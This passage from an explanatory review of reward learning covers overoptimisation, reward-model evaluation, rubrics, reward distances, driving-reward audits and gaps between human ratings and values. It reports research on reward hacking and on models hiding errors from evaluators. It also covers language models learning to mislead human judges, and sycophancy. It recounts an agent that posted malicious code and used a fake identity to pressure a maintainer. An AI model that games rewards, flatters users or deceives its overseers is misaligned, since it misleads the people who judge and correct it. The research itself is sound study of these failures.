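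A learned approximation is less safe. If errors give a loop a slightly positive total, say 0.1 per lap, a system that treats the function as a reward will repeat the loop forever. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the highest-scoring action in each state instead, with no further training.

This argument also gives another way to interpret how developers train chat models. The usual method scores each reply as if the conversation ended there, even though it continues. If evaluators judge by regret, they already consider where each reply leads when they choose between two. To do that, they must predict how the conversation will go, which seems plausible for a question about cooking but much less so for a long software project.

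A developer could also change how people answer instead of changing the preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to do this. Showing people the regret or the summed reward of each clip brought their choices close to the intended model, but nobody can calculate those numbers without already knowing the true reward. Training people to judge by one of the models also worked, but when they had to apply the training to a new task, it failed for one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question helped only for some models and settings.

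### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it predicts correctly. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training changes which answers the policy gives.

Suppose a language model gives plain answers 79.9% of the time, careful answers 20% of the time, and answers that cite an invented but convincing source 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The reward model has learned 0, 1 and 3, so its only mistake is to like the invented sources. If we draw pairs of different kinds from the model's answers, it orders 99.4% of them correctly. The exact solution above gives the policy that results from each penalty:

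| Penalty λ | Answers with invented sources | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 15.1% | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 93.3% | 2.86 | −4.60 |

Leo Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

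In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues defined a policy's regret as the gap between its true value and that of the best policy, which differs from the regret of a clip. They proved that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow a policy with high regret, and similar problems persist with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

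How low the error must be depends on *coverage*, meaning how often the data include the behaviour that the policy ends up choosing. In the table's example, the mean squared error over the original answers is only 0.064. An answer that makes up 0.1% of the data can still have an error of √(0.064/0.001), or 8, without exceeding that average, and this is the error on invented sources. If invented sources made up 10% of the data, the same average would limit the error on them to 0.8.

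*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage in this way to bound regret in terms of prediction error for reward models trained on numerical ratings. It compares fitting each rating with fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Taking differences cancels anything that raises every rating for a prompt, such as a popular topic, but can make the estimates noisier. For linear reward models, neither approach is always better.

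A proxy reward's errors can lead to overoptimisation even when they are random rather than systematic. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. Among many answers of similar quality, the one with the highest proxy score probably has favourable noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for errors. The paper concludes that accuracy alone can miss overoptimisation.

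Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers' scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. The minimum training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold.

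They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that gets almost every pair wrong. For example, suppose a reward model scores 100 answers, putting the best one far ahead but reversing the order of the rest. It orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, but training with it still favors the best answer. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between reward variance and training speed. In some of them, a proxy with more spread-out scores led to better results than the true reward. The same reward model can also work well for one language model but not another, because the two produce different answers.

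### What a proxy costs

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for how much is lost by training on a proxy instead of the true reward. If the proxy overrates an answer by N, this multiplies the answer's weight in the trained policy by exp(N/λ). For the invented sources, N is 8, so the factor is about 3,000 when λ is 1 and about 9 million when λ is 0.5. This is why modestly weakening the penalty can move a policy from its best true score to a disastrous one.

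Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the outcome before any training. The developer samples answers from the original model, scores them with both the proxy and a better evaluator, and weights each answer by exp(proxy score/λ). In their experiments, the estimates usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt. Developers can use this method to compare candidate reward models with little compute, but it can miss rare exploits. A thousand samples would contain no invented source 37% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the estimates converge slowly when λ is small.

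A common defence is an *ensemble*, which averages the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the effect of independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so sixteen models reduce it to about a quarter. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the models share. If the same convincing references wrongly raised every model's score, they would raise the average too. Developers often build the members of an ensemble from the same base model, which makes shared errors likely. The theorem explains why ensembles reduced reward hacking in earlier experiments without eliminating it.

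Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute part of the problem to Bradley–Terry training. In their view, it captures which answer people prefer but not by how much, so errors can be arbitrarily large even at the lowest possible loss. This claim is clearest for unanimous choices, where the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. The claim seems too strong where people disagree, because the rate of disagreement then carries information about the size of the gap. The researchers suggest asking evaluators how much better one answer is.

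### Fresh comparisons as the policy changes

If a reward model fails on behaviour it has rarely seen, developers can collect more comparisons once that behaviour appears. In the example with λ at 0.5, training raises the share of answers with invented sources from 0.1% to 15%. The share of random pairs that include at least one such answer rises from 0.2% to 28%, so evaluators have a good chance of catching the problem.

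Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model captured only part of the true reward because the early clips came from a policy that played quite differently from the later one.

New comparisons help only if evaluators recognise what is wrong with the answers. If nobody checks the references, more comparisons of answers with invented sources will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

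### Repairing a hand-written reward

Designers who already have a reward that works in most situations may not need to learn a new one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, the system trains on the current reward, and evaluators compare its runs with those of a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. The method then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

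In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, a traffic system blocked on-ramps to raise the average speed. Evaluators shown a blocked ramp and ordinary driving would prefer ordinary driving. A correction to the reward could fit that preference by raising the score of ordinary driving or by lowering the score of blocking ramps. The method favours lowering the score of blocking ramps, because it penalises changes to the scores of runs that people preferred. It also penalises changes wherever the original reward already agreed with the evaluators. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in other ways.

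Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the tomato-watering grid. After the first round of comparisons, no competing method outperformed it on any of them. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, correcting the reward with comparisons chosen by uncertainty, and staying close to the reference policy. Several of them also collected fresh comparisons every round, but their results often swung up and down because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy. Which behaviours people compare seems to matter as much as how recent the comparisons are.

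In these tests, a program rather than a person chose between complete runs, using the true reward and the Bradley–Terry formula, so the results don't show how well the method works when evaluators overlook things. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, which suggests that exploitable errors remained.

The method guarantees that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people choose based on regret, make no errors, and compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies. Even then, the repaired reward is unhackable only with respect to those two policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that unhackability over all policies, a far stronger property, is nearly unattainable.

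### Written rubrics and principles

A *rubric* is a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines and −4 for recommending a dose without any basis. A grader, usually another language model, checks the response against each criterion, and the total is the reward.

One advantage of rubrics over comparisons is that a rubric score has a fixed meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a harmful request that gets two bad answers. One gives the instructions directly, and the other says "I cannot help with that" and then gives them anyway. The second might win a comparison, but neither is safe. A rubric that awards points for withholding the instructions would give both answers zero. Developers can also read a rubric to see why an answer scored well, and add a criterion when they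 find a gap. Both are much harder with a reward model's millions of learned numbers.

But a rubric can only reward what its authors thought to include. An answer that spends five paragraphs calling chest pain harmless and mentions emergency care only in its last line still earns the 5 points. The authors must also judge how much weight to give each item. With the points above, an answer that advises emergency care and asks about medicines but invents a dose scores 4, while an answer that only asks about medicines scores 3. A doctor might well rank them the other way round.

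The grader can also fail. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings in which models learn to exploit their evaluator, for example by following instructions selectively or concealing errors. Under strong training, a model may learn to convince the grader that it has met a criterion even when it hasn't.

Some developers instead write general principles, such as "choose the more honest answer", and have people or an AI system compare answers according to them. The choices then train a reward model as usual. A principle covers cases that no list of criteria would anticipate, but the evaluator has to interpret it. Research by Maarten Buyl and colleagues in 2025, cited by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, found that evaluators have substantial discretion in applying such principles and often reach different verdicts. If one answer is blunt and accurate and the other is tactful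 but slightly vague, two people who sincerely follow "choose the more helpful answer" can pick different ones.

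## Testing whether an objective agrees with human judgement

Developers usually test an objective by training a system on it and watching what the system does. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result doesn't show whether the objective or the training was at fault. A good result can also mislead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. A system trained on this reward goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the objective's ranking with the user's before training would have exposed the error.

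### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether published reward functions for self-driving cars rank trips as people would. They surveyed 19 papers, examined ten closely, and could estimate the necessary returns for nine. They compared three trips: the car arrives safely, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. Almost anyone would rank staying parked above the crash, but seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash higher, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody.

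One of the seven was for a simulated roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earns up to 5 points for its speed and loses 0.1. It also loses 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane.

| Trip | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 1,225 |
| Crash halfway | 601.5 |
| Stay parked | −50 |

The collision penalty is about what the car earns in a fifth of a second of driving, so it hardly affects the total.

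Two reward functions put the trips in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. The continuity axiom provides the test, since some gamble between arriving and crashing must be worth the same as staying parked. In a reward function for crossing intersections, each fifth of a second costs 0.01, a collision costs 10 and getting across earns 1. A successful turn takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Crashing halfway returns −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1. If p is the probability of getting across, the break-even point satisfies

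0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

so p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashed on 16% of its turns would still rank above one that never moved. This calculation ignores discounting, but applying the developers' discount of 0.99 at every step only lowers the acceptable crash rate to about 13%.

The stricter of the two functions allows about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often. The figure of 2,000 is rough because it depends on assumed trip lengths (only 40 metres for the stricter function) and compares simulated collisions with crashes reported to the police. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain such a large difference.

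Knox and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a harsh penalty teaches a policy that still drives badly to stay parked forever. They suggest starting from a more competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. They also found a likely reason the errors persisted. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning algorithm and one length of training but still rank trips badly. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), driving researchers were still paying too little attention to reward design three years later.

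Comparing gambles can reveal errors in an objective that comparing single trips would miss. Suppose a taxi's reward is the share of the route it covers. One service always drops passengers off halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average a reward of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the one that cancels.

### A score for agreement

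Each comparison in the audit gives only a pass or a fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many comparisons into one number, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks some trajectories, or lotteries over trajectories, and the designer ranks the same items by their expected return. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

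P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and a score of −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, more than staying parked. Most people would rank the risky driver below the parked car. The three outcomes and the risky driver make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the reward for a crash were −90, the risky driver would tie with the parked car, and the correlation would rise to 5/√(6 × 5), or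 0.91.

Unlike most measures of a reward's quality, the coefficient doesn't require a known true reward. Shaping doesn't affect it, as long as the items in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution over states. Its main weakness is counting every pair equally, however serious the mistake. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. If the reward misorders only one pair, ranking a crash above staying parked, the coefficient is still 64/66, or 0.97, and a designer who looked only at the score would probably approve the reward.

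Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a simulated creature that has to find food and water on a small grid and can't eat while thirsty. They could always see a ranking of 12 trajectories, presented as a domain expert's. They chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time with the ranking alone, and 93% of the time when they could also see each reward's coefficient. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient. The ranking actually came from the same measure that was later used to evaluate the trained policies, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the preferences behind it are correct.

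In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the coefficient, and systems trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five. The spread among those five implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

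To save this labour, the same researchers trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. This version scores each pair by the hyperbolic tangent of the difference in returns, which levels off for large differences, so one mislabelled pair can't distort the fit as much as under the standard loss. On the lander task, systems trained on the learned rewards succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard loss, though that difference could be chance. Systems trained on the task's built-in reward succeeded 100% of the time. A developer who trains on the coefficient needs fresh comparisons to test the result, because the model has already been fitted to the old ones.

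### Distances between reward functions

If a trusted reward function already exists, a developer can measure how far a new one is from it. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't work, because shaping can change every number without changing the ranking of policies. Gleave and colleagues avoid this problem with a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison:

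1. Add shaping to each reward to bring it to a standard form, so that rewards that differ only by shaping become identical.
2. Choose a sample of transitions, and find the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over that sample.
3. Take √[(1 − ρ)/2] as the distance. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that also do not change when reward is moved between an action's possible next states, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage over acting at random, scales the resulting functions to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

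The table compares the cleaning robot's original rewards with three others to show how the two approaches differ. The STARC distance is halved so that it also runs from 0 to 1.

| Other reward function | Same ranking of policies? | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original after shaping | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for mopping anywhere, 0 for sweeping | Yes | 0.36 | 0 |
| The original with mopping B raised from 1 to 2 | No | 0.26 | 0.16 |

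The original rewards give 1 more at A than those in the second row, whatever the robot does there. This robot has to alternate between A and B, so the extra reward can't affect the ranking, and the STARC distance leaves it out. In a building where the robot could stay at A, the extra reward would matter. The EPIC distance includes it because Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that doesn't depend on how the environment behaves. As a result, the EPIC distance is larger for this change, which is harmless here, than for the one that puts the hated policy 12 above 21.

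The two distances also come with different guarantees. For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues prove that following the best policy for one reward, instead of the best policy for the other, loses at most

16 × K × (size of the reward) × distance / (1 − discount).

K is large if the best policies make transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound holds even in environments with different transition probabilities, if the sample covers the transitions those policies make. But it can be very loose. For the last row of the table, K is 4 and the bound is more than 200, while the robot's best and worst policies differ by only 10. The distance would have to fall to about 0.01 for the bound to be useful.

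STARC's guarantee covers every pair of policies. A switch that doesn't lower the proxy value can lower the true value by at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst true values. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so some such switch always lowers the true value at least in proportion to the distance. A distance of 0 therefore means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. The constants depend on the environment, so we can't work out the possible loss from the 0.16 in the table alone, but in this small case we can find it directly. Switching from policy 21 to one that never mops A and mops B 56% of the time leaves the altered value at 10.53 but lowers the true value from 10.53 to 7.89, about a quarter of the whole range.

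Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no such guarantee. Its bound grows with the size of the reward values, which shaping can make very large without changing what any policy can gain or lose. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, one STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC is harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

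EPIC has a further difficulty with learned rewards. It standardises a reward by evaluating it on transitions that may never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such transitions, because its training data contained nothing similar.

### Benchmarks for language reward models

Developers of language models rarely have a trusted reward to measure against, so they use benchmarks of prompts with answers already judged better or worse. Saumya Malik and colleagues released one such benchmark, RewardBench 2, in 2025. Most of its prompts come with one good answer and three worse ones, and a reward model is correct only if it scores the good one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and relevance, and some questions have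 several correct answers. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. The scores were good predictors when the reward model picked the best of several answers from a fixed language model, which is almost the benchmark's own task. They were less reliable when a language model was trained against the reward model. A high-scoring reward model could give poor results if it came from a different base model than the language model being trained. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward model can suit one language model but not another. A benchmark can therefore help a developer discard weak reward models, but choosing among strong ones probably takes trial runs with the language model they plan to train.

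### Building a reward from stated preferences

The tests so far apply to a finished reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for building agreement with human judgement into a reward as it is designed. The procedure produces a linear reward, which multiplies each measured outcome by a weight and adds up the results.

The designer first lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimise time", which is a *fundamental objective*. Each fundamental objective then needs a measure, such as trip duration in seconds, and this can reintroduce the proxy problem. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would also score badly on both.

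The listed measurements often overlap, so the designer draws a graph of which ones cause which. A measurement counts as covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose distance and speed together determine trip time and fuel use. If measuring distance costs 1, speed 2, trip time 3 and fuel use 4, selecting distance and speed covers all four measurements for 3, while measuring the two outcomes would cost 7. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest selection even in large graphs.

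A linear reward may be unable to express an outcome even when its terms cover it. A 10 km trip at 50 km/h takes as long as a 20 km trip at 100 km/h, and a 10 km trip at 25 km/h takes as long as a 20 km trip at 50 km/h. A linear reward on distance and speed produces both ties only if both weights are zero, so no useful reward of this kind ranks trips by time. Shi and Knox expect the terms to capture such relationships, which here means including trip time as a term. Replacing outcomes with their causes also goes against the advice in Knox's driving audit to reward what people want to achieve, not how to achieve it.

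In the last step, the designer finds the weights by asking people to compare imaginary trips. Suppose the only terms are time and money, and a minute is worth between £0 and £1. The designer asks whether a person would rather save 10 minutes or £5. If they choose the minutes, a minute is worth at least 50p, and the next question offers 10 minutes or £7.50. Seven answers narrow the value to within a penny. With more terms, the designer chooses each question to divide the region of remaining possible weights through its centre. For n terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate.

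The procedure guarantees that the remaining weights agree with every answer so far. If the person's preferences really are a weighted sum of the chosen terms, and they answer every question correctly, the weights also approach the true ones. Shi and Knox describe the answers as free of conflict by construction, because each question concerns a choice that earlier answers left open. The procedure therefore can't detect a mistake. Suppose someone who values a minute at 80p accidentally chooses the £5. The range becomes 0 to 50p, and they choose the minutes in every later question. The estimate settles just below 50p, and no conflict between answers reveals the mistake.

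Shi and Knox report no experiments, but *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a closely related method. Two language models discuss a task and write the reward terms as code. The method then learns the terms' weights from comparisons of imaginary trajectories, which differ in at most two terms so that they are easier to judge. On pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving, the resulting rewards had higher alignment coefficients than rewards that a language model wrote directly. The comparisons came from a known true reward or from a language model, so the experiments didn't test how well people can answer the questions.

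### Behaviour nobody thought to test

All these tests depend on which behaviour the tester includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a simulated object that has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured the EPIC distance from the true reward to both Mirage and an ordinary reward learned from comparisons, using three samples of behaviour.

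| Behaviour in the sample | Mirage | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| An expert's actions | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

On the first two samples, Mirage looks like the better reward. But systems trained on it had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Random actions rarely reached the spot, and the expert had no reason to go near it. The mixture exposed the problem because the expert's actions took the object round the wall and the random ones took it off the direct path. Training finds such places much more reliably because it searches for whatever gives the most reward.

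Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated their alignment coefficients on 500 trajectories from systems being trained on the true reward. A high coefficient on those trajectories does not establish how a system trained on the new reward would behave.

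## Where human evaluations depart from human values

Suppose a developer has solved every problem described so far, and the learned objective ranks all policies exactly as the evaluators would. A system trained on it will do whatever the evaluators judge best. That may still not be what people want, because evaluators can judge badly and their approval may be the wrong thing to optimize.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system could aim to follow, each of which answers an objection to an earlier one:

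| Target | What the system does | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People make choices that harm them, and rarely face emergencies that would show what they prefer in one |
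| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing can be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | Someone has to decide whose moral beliefs count |

The ratings used to train a reward model are closest to revealed preferences, because they are choices people make on the spot. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an assistant to check her loan application, which contains an error that makes the shop look profitable. She likes the reply "no problems found", but if she knew about the error, she would prefer a reply that pointed it out. If the bank would never notice and the loan would keep the shop open through a bad winter, leaving the error in might be best for her. But if she thinks it is wrong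 to borrow on false figures, correcting the error would fit her values better.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target for AI alignment, partly because preferences adapt to circumstances. People may learn to ask for little because they have had little. Gabriel favours values as the target because principles can combine the other candidates, for example by letting people direct a system freely unless they would harm someone else. He also argues that no amount of data about what people choose or believe can settle what a system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds his definition of values too vague to use and proposes defining them as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else.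 Researchers could then ask people about choices they made according to their values.

### Judging from part of the record

Evaluators often see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a system trains on unlimited comparisons from such evaluators.

In one example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can either stop there or try to install a second program. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. Evaluators see only a log, and the assistant can run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure doesn't. If a hidden failure is 1 point worse than an open one, its total is −5.

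An evaluator whose log ends after the driver can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. If they think the two equally likely, they value this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. That is better than the −4 they give to a visible failure. If half of all attempts succeed, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
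| Install and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the learned policy looks better to evaluators than the truly best policy does and makes them overestimate results by more. Training favors hiding errors here as long as the evaluator thinks there is less than a 5/6 chance that a silent log conceals a failure.

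Evaluators who distrust silence can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on a detailed record, which people dislike reading. Stopping early is worth 1, a quiet success 6, a success with the detailed record 5 and a failure 0. Half of all attempts succeed, so installing quietly is the best policy, with an average value of 3. But suppose the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success. They then value a silent log at 1.5, so they rate quiet installation at only 0.75. Installing with the detailed record is worth 2.5, and the evaluator rates it at 2.5, so training selects it. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up true value to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting documenting last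 week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

If the evaluator is instead 90% sure that silence means success, they value a silent log at 5.5. The assistant then does best by skipping the installation and taking credit for it.

Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best to evaluators must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if three conditions hold: what happened fully determines what evaluators see, the truly best policy doesn't look best, and the policy that looks best isn't truly best.

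A developer who knows what the evaluators saw and believed can correct for it when fitting the reward. In four small simulated tests, the corrected method found the best policy three times and the standard method never did. One of those three successes was luck, because the comparisons didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal how people value the two cases separately. The correction also requires separating what evaluators believe from what they want, which is hard to do from their choices alone.

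### Approval without correctness

Even evaluators who can see everything may not have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two language models of 7 billion parameters and tested whether people could still judge their answers. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests.

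The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer and students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
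|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to argue consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

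These models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. But the experiment tested real people, and nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception, so it shows that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit human judges as well as reward models.

### Flattery

Coelho and Hale asked people in an international survey what they wanted from AI, and the respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. But people don't always reward it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One was to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change. Two were to be agreeable, either mildly or strongly, and the last left its default behaviour unchanged. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different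 answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%.

About 400 people then each used one of the versions, either to discuss topics such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. A developer who chose among the versions by these ratings would reject the most accurate one.

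The accuracy scores, however, came from factual questions, while the discussions concerned matters of opinion. Some participants may reasonably have disliked being contradicted where there was no right answer. The two agreeable versions also got no higher ratings than the default, which was already fairly agreeable and sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of questions.

Researchers disagree about how much of this *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with and flatter users, comes from human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three large collections of human comparisons, the preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average. But ties are common, and the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. Preference data therefore seem to encourage flattery only in some kinds of conversation.

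Part of the disagreement is about how to measure sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes *regressive* sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, from *progressive* sycophancy, in which it abandons a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that counting changed answers conflates how far a user's claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after the initial stage changes that firmness far more than it changes the effect of the user's claim.

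Flattery is easier to see in personal advice. The same paper describes a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than human advisers did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Two people in the same quarrel could each ask for advice and be told they were right. Both might give their answers the top rating, and training on a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reinforce the flattery.

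Users may also give higher ratings to answers that distort their judgement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their views, and came to think of themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also rated the agreeable answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the models again.

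Paul Christiano warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described training on human comparisons as a temporary measure, because it gives systems an incentive to score highly rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a safety test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When the affected software's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second identity, posing as a user of the software, to argue that the change was reasonable. This shows a system winning approval by deceiving the person whose approval it needed, although it isn't a case of gaming a reward, because the maintainer wasn't supplying a training signal.

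### Helping the evaluator

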